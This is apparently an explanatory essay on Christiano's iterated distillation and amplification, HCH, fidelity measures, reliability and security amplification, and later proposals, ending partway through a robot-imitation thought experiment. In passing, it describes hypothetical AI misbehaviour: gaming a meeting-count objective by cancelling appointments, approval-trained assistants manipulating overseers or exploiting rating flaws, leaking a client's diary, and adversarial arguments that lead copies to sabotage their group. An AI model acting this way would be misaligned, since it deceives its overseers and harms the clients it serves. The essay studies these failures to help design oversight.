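# Training AI assistants to imitate an aligned human overseer: how capability limits fidelity

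## The overseer, the assistant and the training loop

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to try to do what the people they work for want. One family of proposals starts by training a model to behave as a trusted human would, only faster. Many copies of that model then help the human supervise a stronger one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the original version in essays he wrote between 2015 and 2018.

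The *overseer* is the person, sometimes helped by AI, whose judgements or actions supply the training signal. The *assistant* is the learned model that stands in for the overseer. An *aligned* system tries to do what the people it works for want, whether or not it can do it well.

### Why copy a person

Designers often train a system to act by writing an objective, which is a formula that scores results, and adjusting the system until it scores well. For example, a personal assistant that schedules meetings might be scored on the number it books without a clash. A weak system will learn to read calendars, but a strong one may learn that it can also prevent clashes by cancelling the client's existing appointments, or raise its count by splitting one long meeting into six short ones. The designers can forbid each trick they think of, but a system that searches harder will find tricks they have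 not thought of.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) traced accidents of this kind to a wrong objective, and other accidents to an objective that is too expensive to evaluate often. A careful person's opinion of every action would be a far better objective than a count of meetings, but paying her to review everything would be far too expensive. This is why a learned copy of her is appealing.

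The copy is also supposed to be safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, gives the starkest version of the argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A model that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to distinguish from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. The argument depends heavily on the imitator being advanced, so it is weaker for a model that copies badly.

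Christiano expected that a system could copy its overseer somewhat badly and still behave acceptably. In an essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, he wrote that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of a plan that kills the user. He thought that a wide range of behaviours, such as asking the user what to do, were good enough, and that a system starting with any of them would end up behaving the same way. However, such a system has only as much foresight as its user.

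### Two ways to distil an overseer

*Distillation* means training a fast model, the *student*, to reproduce the behaviour of a slower or more expensive system, the *teacher*. Here the teacher is the overseer, and the student can learn from her in two main ways.

With *imitation learning*, the model learns to output what the overseer would output in the same situation. Suppose the overseer is an experienced personal assistant, and a client asks her for an hour with the Lisbon office next week. The developers record the request, the calendars she looked at and the email she sent. They train the model to give that email a high probability given the request and the calendars, and repeat this over thousands of requests. When a new request comes in, the model draws a reply from the distribution it has learned. This is an ordinary technique. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?*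 that translation systems copy human translators and voice transcription systems copy human transcribers.

With *approval-based training*, the model learns to take actions that the overseer, or a model of the overseer, rates highly. For the same request, the assistant proposes several actions, such as offering Tuesday at ten, offering Thursday at four, or asking whether Lisbon could join by phone. The overseer doesn't have time to rate every proposal, so in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* Christiano suggests asking her only some of the time and using her answers to train a model of her judgement. The assistant takes the action with the highest predicted rating. She rates each proposal before anyone acts on it, so the assistant can't raise its rating by arranging events to please her afterwards.

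How the overseer uses the rating scale matters. In Christiano's example, a driver reaches a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Suppose the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold, and rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, far above any alternative, because the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be.

An imitator chooses from roughly the range of things the overseer does, but it may do them clumsily, and it is stuck if her way of working is beyond its abilities. An approval-trained assistant can use a method she would never have tried, provided she would recognise it as good. But because it searches for actions she will rate highly, it can find ones that only look good to her. Ryan Carey commented under the essay on Arbital that actions close to human ones may well be fine, while a system that optimises runs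 into unforeseen maxima. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano therefore recommended approval for weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation for reasoners strong enough to succeed at it. He added that real systems would probably have uneven abilities and might be able to manipulate a person they could not yet imitate.

### One turn of the loop

An assistant that faithfully copies a person is no wiser than that person. Christiano's *iterated distillation and amplification* is meant to get past that limit. *Amplification* combines a human with many calls to an assistant so that together they decide better than either alone. In Ajeya Cotra's summary, H is the human overseer, A[n] is the assistant after turn n, Amplify(H, A[n]) is the human working with many copies of that assistant, and Distill is any training method that turns an overseer into a fast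 model.

H first trains A[0] by imitation, or by another method that keeps it close to what H would do. Cotra's example is again a personal assistant. She assumes A[0] is nearly as good at the job as H, though a real first assistant might be far weaker. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can run many copies at once.

H then takes on a job with help from copies of A[0]. One finds a time for the client's recurring team meetings, another chooses the client's lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. Each answers in moments, about as well as H would have over a longer time. H reads the answers, combines them and decides. This larger system, Amplify(H, A[0]), uses much more resources per decision than A[0] alone, and it should decide better than H could unaided.

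The last step removes the expense. Amplify(H, A[0]) takes over as overseer, and training produces A[1], a single model that quickly gives the results the whole group would have reached slowly. H then works with copies of A[1], that group trains A[2], and so on. The whole procedure fits on one line:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

The human, H, stays the same from one pass to the next, and only the assistant, A, changes. On the first pass A is an untrained network, so H ignores it and works alone. The first distillation is therefore a copy of H working without an assistant.

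The hope for safety rests on an inductive argument. If H is aligned, if working with aligned copies keeps the group aligned, and if distillation keeps the student aligned, then every A[n] is aligned. (For the scheme to be powerful as well, at least some people must be able to keep improving their decisions by delegating, more or less without limit.) The condition on distillation depends on fidelity and must hold in every round, because any flaw that training introduces into A[1] becomes part of the overseer of A[2].

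### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned to play the board game Go without using any human games. Christiano thought it resembled his own scheme and wrote *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) within days.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training. Before each move the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, in which p suggests lines of play and v judges the positions they lead to. The search produces its own move probabilities, π, which are usually much stronger than p. The program plays itself to the end of a game, the rules give the winner z,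 and training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. So p moves towards what the search decided and v towards who won. With a better network the search improves, and p has a new target to chase. In Christiano's terms the search is Amplify and the training of p is Distill.

The Go results also show how much of the search's strength a distilled network can fail to capture. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The finished program rated 5,185 with search, and the same network rated 3,055 when it picked moves without search.

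The loop has no equivalent of z, because Go has a fixed rule for who won, but no rule settles whether a client's week was well arranged or a piece of advice was wise. Charlie Steiner raised this in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that the loop is grounded too, because at some point a human answers with no assistant to consult. Steiner agreed that this applies when training data is being collected. But a simulated consultation between assistants produces only more of the assistants' opinions, whereas a simulated game of Go produces a winner even when both sides move at random.

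AlphaGo Zero also differs from Christiano's loop in that it only had to win, not resemble a human. DeepMind trained another network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. In Christiano's loop, the assistant's resemblance to a trusted human is the reason to trust the system at all, so an assistant that has drifted away from its overseer is a failure even if it is strong.

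### Measuring how close the copy is

*Fidelity* is how closely the assistant's behaviour matches the overseer's, under a stated measure. The usage comes from *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes how well a student model matches its teacher's predictions from how well it predicts the right answers on new data. The paper measures fidelity by *top-1 agreement*, the share of cases in which teacher and student give the same answer the highest probability, and by the average *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between their predicted probabilities.

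KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which comes first. Write T(v) for the probability that the overseer, as teacher, takes action v, and S(v) for the assistant's probability. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the two versions:

Forward: KL(T‖S) = Σ T(v) · log [T(v) / S(v)]

Reverse: KL(S‖T) = Σ S(v) · log [S(v) / T(v)]

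Both are zero when the distributions are identical. The forward version averages over what the overseer does, so it penalizes the assistant for leaving out things she does. The reverse version averages over what the assistant does, so it penalizes the assistant for doing things she would not.

Suppose that on a certain kind of request the overseer books the meeting at once 90% of the time and checks with the client first 10% of the time, while the assistant checks only 1% of the time. With natural logarithms,

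KL(T‖S) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.144

KL(S‖T) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.071

The same mismatch is twice as large when measured in one direction as in the other. Zero probabilities have a larger effect. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026), a paper on distillation, explains that forward KL goes to infinity when the student's probability for something the teacher does falls to zero, and reverse KL does so when the teacher's probability for something the student does falls to zero.

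| Overseer | Assistant | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks first 10% of the time | Checks first 1% of the time | 0.144 | 0.071 | 100% |
| Checks first 10% of the time | Never checks | infinite | 0.105 | 100% |
| Never leaks the client's diary | Leaks it 1% of the time | 0.010 | infinite | 100% |

In the bottom row, an assistant that leaks a private diary once in a hundred requests has an almost perfect forward score, and the leak doesn't affect top-1 agreement at all. Yet ordinary imitation of recorded behaviour minimises forward KL. Stanton and colleagues note that the standard training loss equals the forward KL from the data to the student, up to a constant. The π · log p term in AlphaGo Zero's loss also trains the network to minimise forward KL.

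Training on reverse KL instead is not a simple fix, because the results can depend heavily on the learning rate. When Piskorz and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter language models into 1-billion-parameter ones, the students trained on forward KL averaged 71–73% accuracy on reasoning tasks in every set-up, while those trained on reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

Free text needs other measures, because two emails can have the same meaning in different words. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures how much the teacher's and student's answers overlap in wording and how close they are in a numerical representation of meaning. Fidelity on these scores was only weakly related to how well the student performed.

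Agreement with a teacher can also overstate how much a student has learned from it. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models, trained separately, that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The best and the worst can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the best and the middle one must agree on at least 70%, although neither learned anything from the other. Their remedy is to train a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement came from both being right, and the first student learned nothing specific to its teacher. An assistant that is right about most meetings will likewise agree with any competent overseer, so its agreement with a particular overseer is poor evidence that it has learned that overseer's scruples.

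### What the evidence has to settle

Even people who doubt the loop can find that they need a stand-in for the overseer. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who thinks Christiano's algorithms would not work very well, still sees promise in agents that act only on plans their overseer would approve of. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026), he estimates that such agents would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, far more than anyone could hire people to make, so a "learned substitute" has to make them. He then asks what happens when the substitute's evaluations diverge from the truth.

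That worry divides into three questions:

- How close can the copy be, on measures that would notice a rare but serious departure?
- How does the closeness depend on the assistant's own ability, especially when the assistant is much weaker than the person it copies?
- Is a poor copy merely less useful, like a junior who books awkward times, or is it also unsafe, because it has kept the overseer's manner and authority and lost her habit of checking?

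## Proposals for building a stronger overseer out of weak assistants

### A first assistant well below the human

Cotra's summary of the loop starts with an assistant that is nearly as good as the person it copies. She acknowledged that this would require much more powerful imitation learning than existed at the time. Christiano explained in a comment thread with Vladimir Slepnev that he did not think the scheme depended on it.

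Slepnev objected that an assistant able to do everything its overseer can would need technology close to *uploading*, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. A trusted team of uploads, running fast, could stop other dangerous AIs from arising and work out what to do next, so Slepnev couldn't see what the later rounds of the loop would be for. Christiano replied that the first assistant doesn't have to reach human level. He expected it to be better than people at some things and worse at others, like existing AI, and he treated the overseer's intelligence as a rough upper bound. When Slepnev quoted Cotra's line that the assistant behaves as H would have behaved, Christiano agreed that it "seems wrong/sloppy" and said he would probably correct the passage. A later reader reported that neither published version had changed.

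Slepnev also pointed out that human values are complicated, so an assistant that preserved all of them would end up much like a human. Christiano replied that the assistant doesn't hold a copy of H's values. It tries to help her get what she wants, and represents most of her values only as "what she wants". This is easier for a weak model than imitating her. But hard questions of value then go back to one living person, and Slepnev asked whether she would become a bottleneck for any complex plan. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes assistants that answer when they are confident and otherwise check with their overseer. That eases the bottleneck only if a weak assistant can tell which questions are beyond it.

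Suppose A[0] can add up a client's budget but writes embarrassing emails. The overseer gives it the sums and does everything else herself, so Amplify(H, A[0]) is little more than H with a calculator. The next distillation is then mostly another attempt to copy H working alone, using more data. The Arbital essay on approval-directed bootstrapping predicts this and notes that the assistant might not be much use until it has some training data. Christiano describes a gradual handover, in which the human does the overseeing at the start of training and several copies of the AI do nearly all of it by the end. He expects the rounds of amplification and distillation to run alongside ordinary training and take no longer than it does.

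Useless help is harmless only if H can recognise it. She loses a few seconds when an assistant obviously fails, but an assistant that writes fluently and gets the budget wrong can leave H and her assistants doing worse than H would alone.

If X is the assistant's ability, a is what amplification adds and d is what distillation loses, then one round takes the assistant from X to X + a − d. While the assistant is far below H, a is large because H can always do the job herself, but d cancels nearly all of it because the assistant isn't capable enough to imitate her. At this stage the assistant improves by ordinary learning, and amplification contributes almost nothing. The scheme starts to help when copies of the assistant let H do something she couldn't have done alone in the same time.

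The loss d is also useful in Zhu's description of the procedure as two steps forward and one step back. Each new assistant should be stronger than the last but, because of the loss, much weaker than the group that trained it, so that the group can see through any harmful plan it makes.

### Capability amplification

In October 2016 Christiano described what he called *capability amplification*, the general problem behind the Amplify step. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The task is to use a policy A as a component in building a strictly better policy, A⁺. The builders can think for themselves, use other tools, run as many copies of A as they like and let the copies talk to one another. A⁺ may be extremely inefficient. In Christiano's standard case, A takes one second to run and the builders have one day to produce A⁺'s responses, after which A⁺ does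 nothing.

His example is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. When asked directly, A says it doesn't know. A person then asks how to quantify solubility, and A says to measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much salt dissolves in a litre and gets 360 grams, then asks about sugar and gets 2 kilograms. The person divides the two and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. A could provide both facts, but the person had to come up with the question that connected them.

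Christiano defined a transformation because stating the goal precisely would be a massive project in its own right. It seemed more manageable to define what would count as an improvement on an existing policy, then repeat the improvement.

How far can repetition go? Write A ⪰ B if the people judging are at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that might arise in practice. Then C is *reachable* from A if

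A⁺ ⪰ C, or some policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

A chain of policies leads from A to C, and the amplified form of each policy is at least as good as the next policy. Since the next policy may be worse than the amplified one before it, an assistant that copies only part of what the group could do is still a valid link, provided its own amplified form gets further. Christiano hoped to reach every policy from the empty policy ∅, which never does anything. Its amplified form, ∅⁺, is whatever people can build from scratch in a day.

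The overseer's strength comes mostly from the human and the time spent. In a comment on the proposal, Christiano said that having a weak policy doesn't make the problem any easier. If someone knew an efficient way to turn any weak policy into a stronger one, they could solve the problem by applying that method repeatedly, starting with a neural network with random weights.

An *obstruction* is a way of dividing all policies into a low set and a high set, such that amplifying a policy from the low set never produces one as good as any in the high set. In an artificial example from Christiano, a person's brain contains a random rule f that gives a yes or a no for every string of bits, and the only way to learn f's answer is to read out the string at one bit per second. A procedure that lasts a day can't cover a string longer than 86,400 bits, so policies that know f only up to that length form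 the low set. More rounds of amplification don't help, because each round uses the same person and has the same one-day limit.

In a realistic case, f would be a person's values, which might take much longer than a day to draw out. Christiano thought a system could operate without fully knowing them, since a vague understanding of people might be enough to keep it under human control while it learned the rest. Until then it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things.

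### Where the rounds lead

Let H stand for the human together with every tool except A. The policy ∅⁺ is a simple computation that calls only H. The next policy, ∅⁺⁺, calls H and ∅⁺, so replacing ∅⁺ with its own computation gives a larger computation that calls only H. The same substitution works at every later round, but the work required grows exponentially. If each person asks the level below ten questions, six levels need 111,111 person-days to produce one answer.

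Christiano argued that, under some technical assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point Ω, a policy that further amplification doesn't change. Nobody could ever compute Ω, but its definition is short, and no number of rounds will produce an ability that Ω lacks. Researchers can therefore study the scheme's limits without training anything. If a large group of copies of H couldn't organise themselves to do a task, the loop can't learn to do it from them.

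Ω closely resembles *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". Zhu explains it with a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine, so Hugh is consulting a Hugh who is consulting a Hugh, without end. In this version, *weak HCH*, the copies of Hugh only pass questions down and answers up. In *strong HCH* they can also talk directly and share a memory that they can read and write, which lets them carry out any computation. Christiano later used "HCH" to mean the strong version.

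Zhu argues for HCH's power by comparing how long people of different intelligence would take to make the same progress. In this argument, someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Someone with an IQ of 160 would take 100 years to match one year of that person's progress, and the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. A person with an IQ of 120 would therefore need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The argument fails if, at any step, the less intelligent person could never reach some of the necessary ideas, however long they thought. Christiano believes there is a threshold of intelligence below which some ideas stay out of reach. He thinks chimpanzees are below it and most people past some level of intelligence are above it.

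A trained assistant would only approximate HCH. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that imitation leads to HCH only with infinite model size, data and training time.

### A relativity textbook written in one-day shifts

Christiano tried the idea on a task he found hard, which was to have copies of H write a very good textbook on general relativity. H is a person who works for a single day and has never encountered calculus. The most natural plans need at least one copy of H to understand relativity, but there may be no way to teach it in a day to someone who doesn't know calculus. The understanding has to be spread across many people, none of whom understands the theory on their own, and together they must still write individual sentences that get it right.

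Parts of the job divide easily. One copy can improve a page about slopes, another can follow a written rule for differentiating x² without knowing what a derivative is for, and a third can check the result. It is much harder to see which copy could explain how curved spacetime bends a planet's path, because it would have to judge whether the wording would mislead a student, and that seems to require understanding the theory. Breaking that judgement into smaller questions helps only if someone knows which questions would settle it.

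Zhu discusses a similar case, in which people without calculus have to build a rocket. Weak HCH would struggle. Strong HCH could keep the knowledge in its shared memory while the people carried out small steps of a larger process, like ants in a colony. Zhu admitted to being unsure how this would work in detail. It also changes what the scheme is for, because the ants don't know what the colony is doing. Among the open problems on Zhu's list is whether people can split up every task they care about without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors". (Whether such a colony would still be aligned is a separate dispute.)

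A more general objection is that short-lived copies can't tell each other enough. A critic raised it against a plan in which simulated researchers who each lasted three months would together do the work of one who lasted six. The critic argued that many computations have to be done in order, and that extra workers can't speed these up much unless there are exponentially many of them. The critic added that if the researchers work one after another instead, the first must fit everything she has learned into whatever she leaves for the second.

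The bottleneck is tighter when each copy lasts only a day. Someone who spends half of an eight-hour day reading at 250 words a minute takes in 60,000 words, about one short book, and has four hours left to add to it. A person in the middle of a hard problem also knows things she would struggle to write down, such as which failed approaches had nearly worked. The critic accepted that giving each copy a job as small as a single logic gate could avoid the bottleneck, but then no copy would exercise any useful judgement. The plan's proposer conceded that his version was probably very inefficient. He hoped instead for an AI that imitates how people improve their opinions over time, so that it could work for a long time without handing its work to another copy.

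### Voting, and mistakes that copies share

Delegation also spreads errors. Suppose an answer depends on ten calls to an assistant that goes badly wrong 1% of the time, and one bad reply spoils the answer. The group then fails nearly 10% of the time. If a student copies the group faithfully, and the next group makes ten calls to that student, the failure rate rises to 63%.

*Reliability amplification* is Christiano's name for the problem of combining agents that usually work into one that works much more often. The obvious method is to ask several and take a vote. With three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

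0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

and with five agents the majority is right 94.2% of the time. But these figures depend on independence, and copies of one model have learned from the same data and tend to stumble on the same questions. Suppose that one question in ten fools every copy in the same way and that the copies err independently on the rest, often enough that each is still right 80% of the time overall. More votes then bring the group closer to 90% and never past it.

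| Agents voting | Independent errors | Half of each agent's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 90% | 80.0% |

Voting also works only if the right answers match. They do for a date calculation, but a delicate email can be written well in hundreds of ways. Christiano describes an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure can get the failure rate below 1%.

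His own procedure therefore includes some discussion. Three agents talk, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent has a small probability ε of being malicious, the probability of two malicious agents is only about 3ε², so the main risk is one malicious agent among the three. Choosing at random among the three proposals in that case would leave the overall failure rate at ε, so any improvement depends on the two good agents being better than chance at spotting a good proposal.

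This gets harder for a long task, because the agent whose first step is chosen may be the only one who knows the planned second step. The agents need a plan they all understand, so that any of them can continue if another fails. Christiano says that two humans deliberating with one malicious superintelligence are probably out of luck, so the agents also need to be about equally able.

All this checking takes time away from the work, so reliability costs capability. Say that a capability step adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a reliability step subtracts Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Some mixture of the two makes the system both abler and safer if

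Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if R′ is 10 and R is 100, one reliability step offsets two capability steps, and the system has a net gain if 2Δ′ is greater than Δ. Christiano thought this condition was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". It is harder to meet when the first assistant is weak, because a weak assistant makes frequent mistakes and judges proposals poorly.

### Protecting the overseer from her inputs

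In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines being struck, one day in a million, by an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies of him can cope with that, because the urge is very unlikely to strike two of them at once. But he also considers what he calls an attack, such as a clever argument that might convince a copy to sabotage the group. Showing that argument to ten copies would lead all ten to sabotage it.

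*Security amplification* is the problem of making a policy more secure, where security means how hard it is to find an input on which the policy behaves badly. Each round of amplification should multiply that difficulty. High fidelity does not protect against such inputs, because a competent imitator inherits the human's vulnerability to threats and tricks. Even a successful method would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human and leave those that training introduced.

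Christiano suggests *meta-execution*, in which no single agent sees the whole input. In his example, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, the agent instead receives a message of the form "the sentence with the list of words x", and it can ask about each word by questioning a copy of itself that has seen that word. The agent works out the meaning from the answers without reading the phrase, and it can behave a little randomly to be harder to steer. An attacker then has to get the group of copies to produce the phrase on their own. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

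Arguments are harder to break into smaller parts, because somebody eventually has to judge them. The group of assistants can ask whether one statement follows from two others, then check the record of how it answered. An attacker could defeat this with a bad argument that also makes the record look convincing, as well as the record of checking that record, and so on at every further level of checking. Christiano had trouble constructing a plausible example, and wasn't sure on what grounds anyone would call such an argument wrong.

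Wei Dai, who has commented on Christiano's proposals for years, argued that keeping inputs small also prevents the human from using much of what she knows. A translator's skill is largely intuitive, and she can't use it if she sees one word at a time instead of a sentence in context. Dai thought the same might be true of an overseer's grasp of *corrigibility*, the disposition to keep people informed and able to correct the system. Suppose a client writes, "Cancel dinner with Anna and put me on the earlier flight." A good personal assistant may sense that something is wrong and ask before doing anything. Someone who sees only the word "cancel" has no reason to ask. Restricting H to small inputs, which Dai and others call *low-bandwidth oversight*, probably makes her easier to copy because there are fewer situations to learn, but it also leaves her with less skill for the assistant to copy.

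It may not keep attackers out either. A group that can pass messages and run programs can carry out any computation, so an input that is harmless to every member might still act as a program on the group as a whole. One commenter compared this to a hacking technique in which an attacker links together fragments of existing code because they can't insert new code. Strong HCH has the same weakness by design, since it was supposed to get the rocket built through its ability to carry out any computation.

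### Imitating the group or pleasing it

Christiano combined these pieces in a system he called ALBA and wrote a prototype. In each round, ALBA makes the current assistant more reliable by approval voting, then amplifies it by letting copies consult one another, as in HCH, and then trains a fast successor on the result. When he added the voting step, he moved reliability from a list of problems marked "will fail" to one marked "needs improvement".

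The successor can learn by imitation, by reinforcement learning on the overseer's ratings, or by a mixture. The choice affects how the overseer's errors spread. If the overseer goes wrong 1% of the time, a perfect imitator does too. If the successor is trained only on ratings, those errors are averaged in with the correct ratings and shift an action's expected rating by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A very bad action therefore still scores badly, and the successor avoids it. Imitation needs a separate reliability step to get the same protection.

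Hubinger treats the two methods as different proposals because repeated training has a different limit in each. In *imitative amplification*, developers repeatedly train the assistant A to imitate Amplify(H, A), and the limit is HCH, a tree of humans only. In *approval-based amplification*, they train A to maximise the approval of Amplify(H, A). The limit is then a tree in which humans alternate with models, each model trained to maximise the approval of a human who consults an earlier model trained the same way. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree, since any of the models might be exploiting flaws in the ratings. If approval measured only how close A's answer came to what the human would have done before seeing it, the limit would again be HCH.

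Each method has the same limits in a tree of assistants as in a single assistant. If hard problems require insights that nobody can divide into steps, neither a tree of humans nor a model trained to imitate it will solve them. A model trained on approval might solve them, but if its persuasive mistakes take years to show, training on approval will seem to work better than it does.

Hubinger would not rely on imitation alone for safety. In one version, Amplify(H, A) inspects A for deceptive or dangerous behaviour each time the target of imitation changes. The inspector is then at least as strong as anything A has learned to imitate, although A could become stronger than its targets if it finds a more compact way of doing what they do. Hubinger also describes how fidelity could mislead. A model that chooses its answers for their consequences might keep them simple, and so less useful, because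 a human who reads simple answers is easier to predict. The model would then match Amplify(H, A) more closely, even though both had got worse.

Christiano's scheme uses imitation to start training the new assistant, but further training is supposed to be the main way of ensuring that it is aligned. Many readers took the scheme to be repeated imitation alone, which Zhu calls a common misconception. In the further training, the amplified group rewards the assistant for good actions and questions it about its reasons, with occasional thorough audits and severe penalties for anything subversive. If the scheme works this way, an inexact copy is less alarming because later training can correct it. But the audits work only if the group can understand how the assistant reached its decision, and in 2018 Christiano listed that among the most important unsolved problems in his programme.

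### A smarter adviser in place of many copies

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed *adversarially robust augmentation and distillation*. He credited Christiano's work as an influence but thought schemes based on HCH looked "highly unstable and doomed", and he wanted a more stable method of amplification. A trusted human, the *principal*, takes advice from an AI that is slightly more intelligent. A carefully designed protocol limits what advice the principal may use. Developers record what the pair does, train a successor to imitate it, and then make the successor the principal for a slightly smarter adviser.

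In Christiano's loop, the new ability comes from many copies working together, while in Wyeth's scheme it comes from the adviser, which developers build by whatever general method produces capable AI. A weak adviser is therefore less of a danger than one that developers accidentally train to be far more capable than the principal. Wyeth says early advisers could be people with access to a language model, and could lag behind the principal in some respects without causing new difficulties.

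Two small gambles show how a principal might use advice from an adviser she doesn't trust. In the first, she can take $6 or bet on ten coded numbers, which the adviser can decode but she can't. The bet draws one of the ten at random and pays $10 if a certain digit of the decoded number is 1. If the adviser decodes seven winners, the bet is worth at least $7 on average and she should accept it. If it decodes only five winners, she can be sure only that the bet is worth at least $5 on average. The adviser may have withheld the other five because they lose, so she should take the $6.

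In the second gamble the adviser gives the same advice, showing her five winners, but this time she has good reason to believe that the remaining five are too hard for it to decode. Its silence about them is therefore no evidence of whether they win. She can give each an even chance of winning, which makes the bet worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50, so she should accept.

In a note he added later, Wyeth doubted this part of the plan because he thought it very hard to put a sensible limit on what a language model can compute, since it may have done a massive amount of the calculation during training and stored the results. Most of the protocol still has to be designed. Wyeth put the chance of catastrophe at about 25% even if people do everything right, and he thought unfaithful imitation was largely a problem for skilled engineers.

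Steven Byrnes argued that engineering wouldn't fix this because imitation learning can capture a snapshot of a person, but not the way she learns and works things out over weeks and months. As evidence, he cited language models trained by imitation, which were strong in areas people already understand but did not update their weights when they figured out something new. If he is right, the first distillation loses more ability than amplification can restore, and every copy is limited like the textbook author who has one day and doesn't know calculus.

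Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also plays chess. Researchers would train AlphaZero by self-play to an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, then train an ordinary network on the full record of its improvement from beginner to that level. They would then see whether the network could continue the trend to 3,500 with no further changes to its weights. Byrnes felt very strongly that it couldn't. Another commenter, Gwern, answered that a language model could write out a search over possible moves as text and then learn from its own improved estimates. Byrnes didn't dispute this, but in Gwern's version the weights change as the model plays, which is what Byrnes had said pure imitation lacks.

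Wyeth at first called the chess claim "certainly false". Once he understood it to cover future imitation learners, he said it would work if the learner could practise on a chess simulator for about as many games as AlphaZero would need. He reasoned that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes replied that a system that starts as an imitator and then keeps learning by another method is no longer a pure imitator, so the argument that imitation is safe no longer covers it. For example, if a Pac-Man player trained to copy people who are kind to the ghosts goes on to improve by maximising its score, the kindness won't last. Wyeth said he instead meant a system trained only to imitate people over longer and longer periods, including how they learn.

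Neither of them had experimental support. Wyeth's version is also short of data, because recording one overseer for a year yields thousands of emails but only one example of how she changes in a year. It would have to learn how people in general learn and then apply that to her, which is very different from fitting a model to her replies.

Wyeth's simpler follow-up, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, accepts the comparison that Slepnev had made as a criticism. It treats alignment as a gradual upload, in which a program learns about one person until it amounts to an emulation of her. Until then, the program has to treat itself as unfinished and aim to have someone finish it. Wyeth suspects that imitation learning with very large neural networks isn't safe by default. He says the biggest obstacle is giving the model everything outside the person that affects what she does, so that it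 has only her to predict. For example, if she checks a share price before replying to a client and the model isn't given that price, it has to predict both the price and her response to it.

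## Thought experiments: imitating a human with different abilities

When a program can copy only part of what a person does, somebody has to decide which partial copy is best. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, shows how badly this choice can go. It discusses a "copycat", an agent whose main attraction is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. But people and machines have very different abilities, and he expected most realistic systems to be unable to copy a person exactly in any rich domain.

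### A robot that can only stack slowly

In one thought experiment, a human is training a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the human stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the human's failures almost exactly. The human would like a slow, successful stack. But because the human never stacks slowly, the best imitation by several natural measures is a robot that fails every time.

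Let s be the share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly, so that it fails in the remaining 1 − s. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over what the robot does, is

KL(robot‖human) = s · log(s/0) + (1 − s) · log[(1 − s)/0.05]

The first term is infinite for any s above zero, because the human's probability of stacking slowly is zero. If the robot always fails, the first term disappears and the second is log 20, or about 3.0 nats using natural logarithms. By this measure, a robot that succeeds slowly once in a million trials is therefore infinitely worse than one that always fails.

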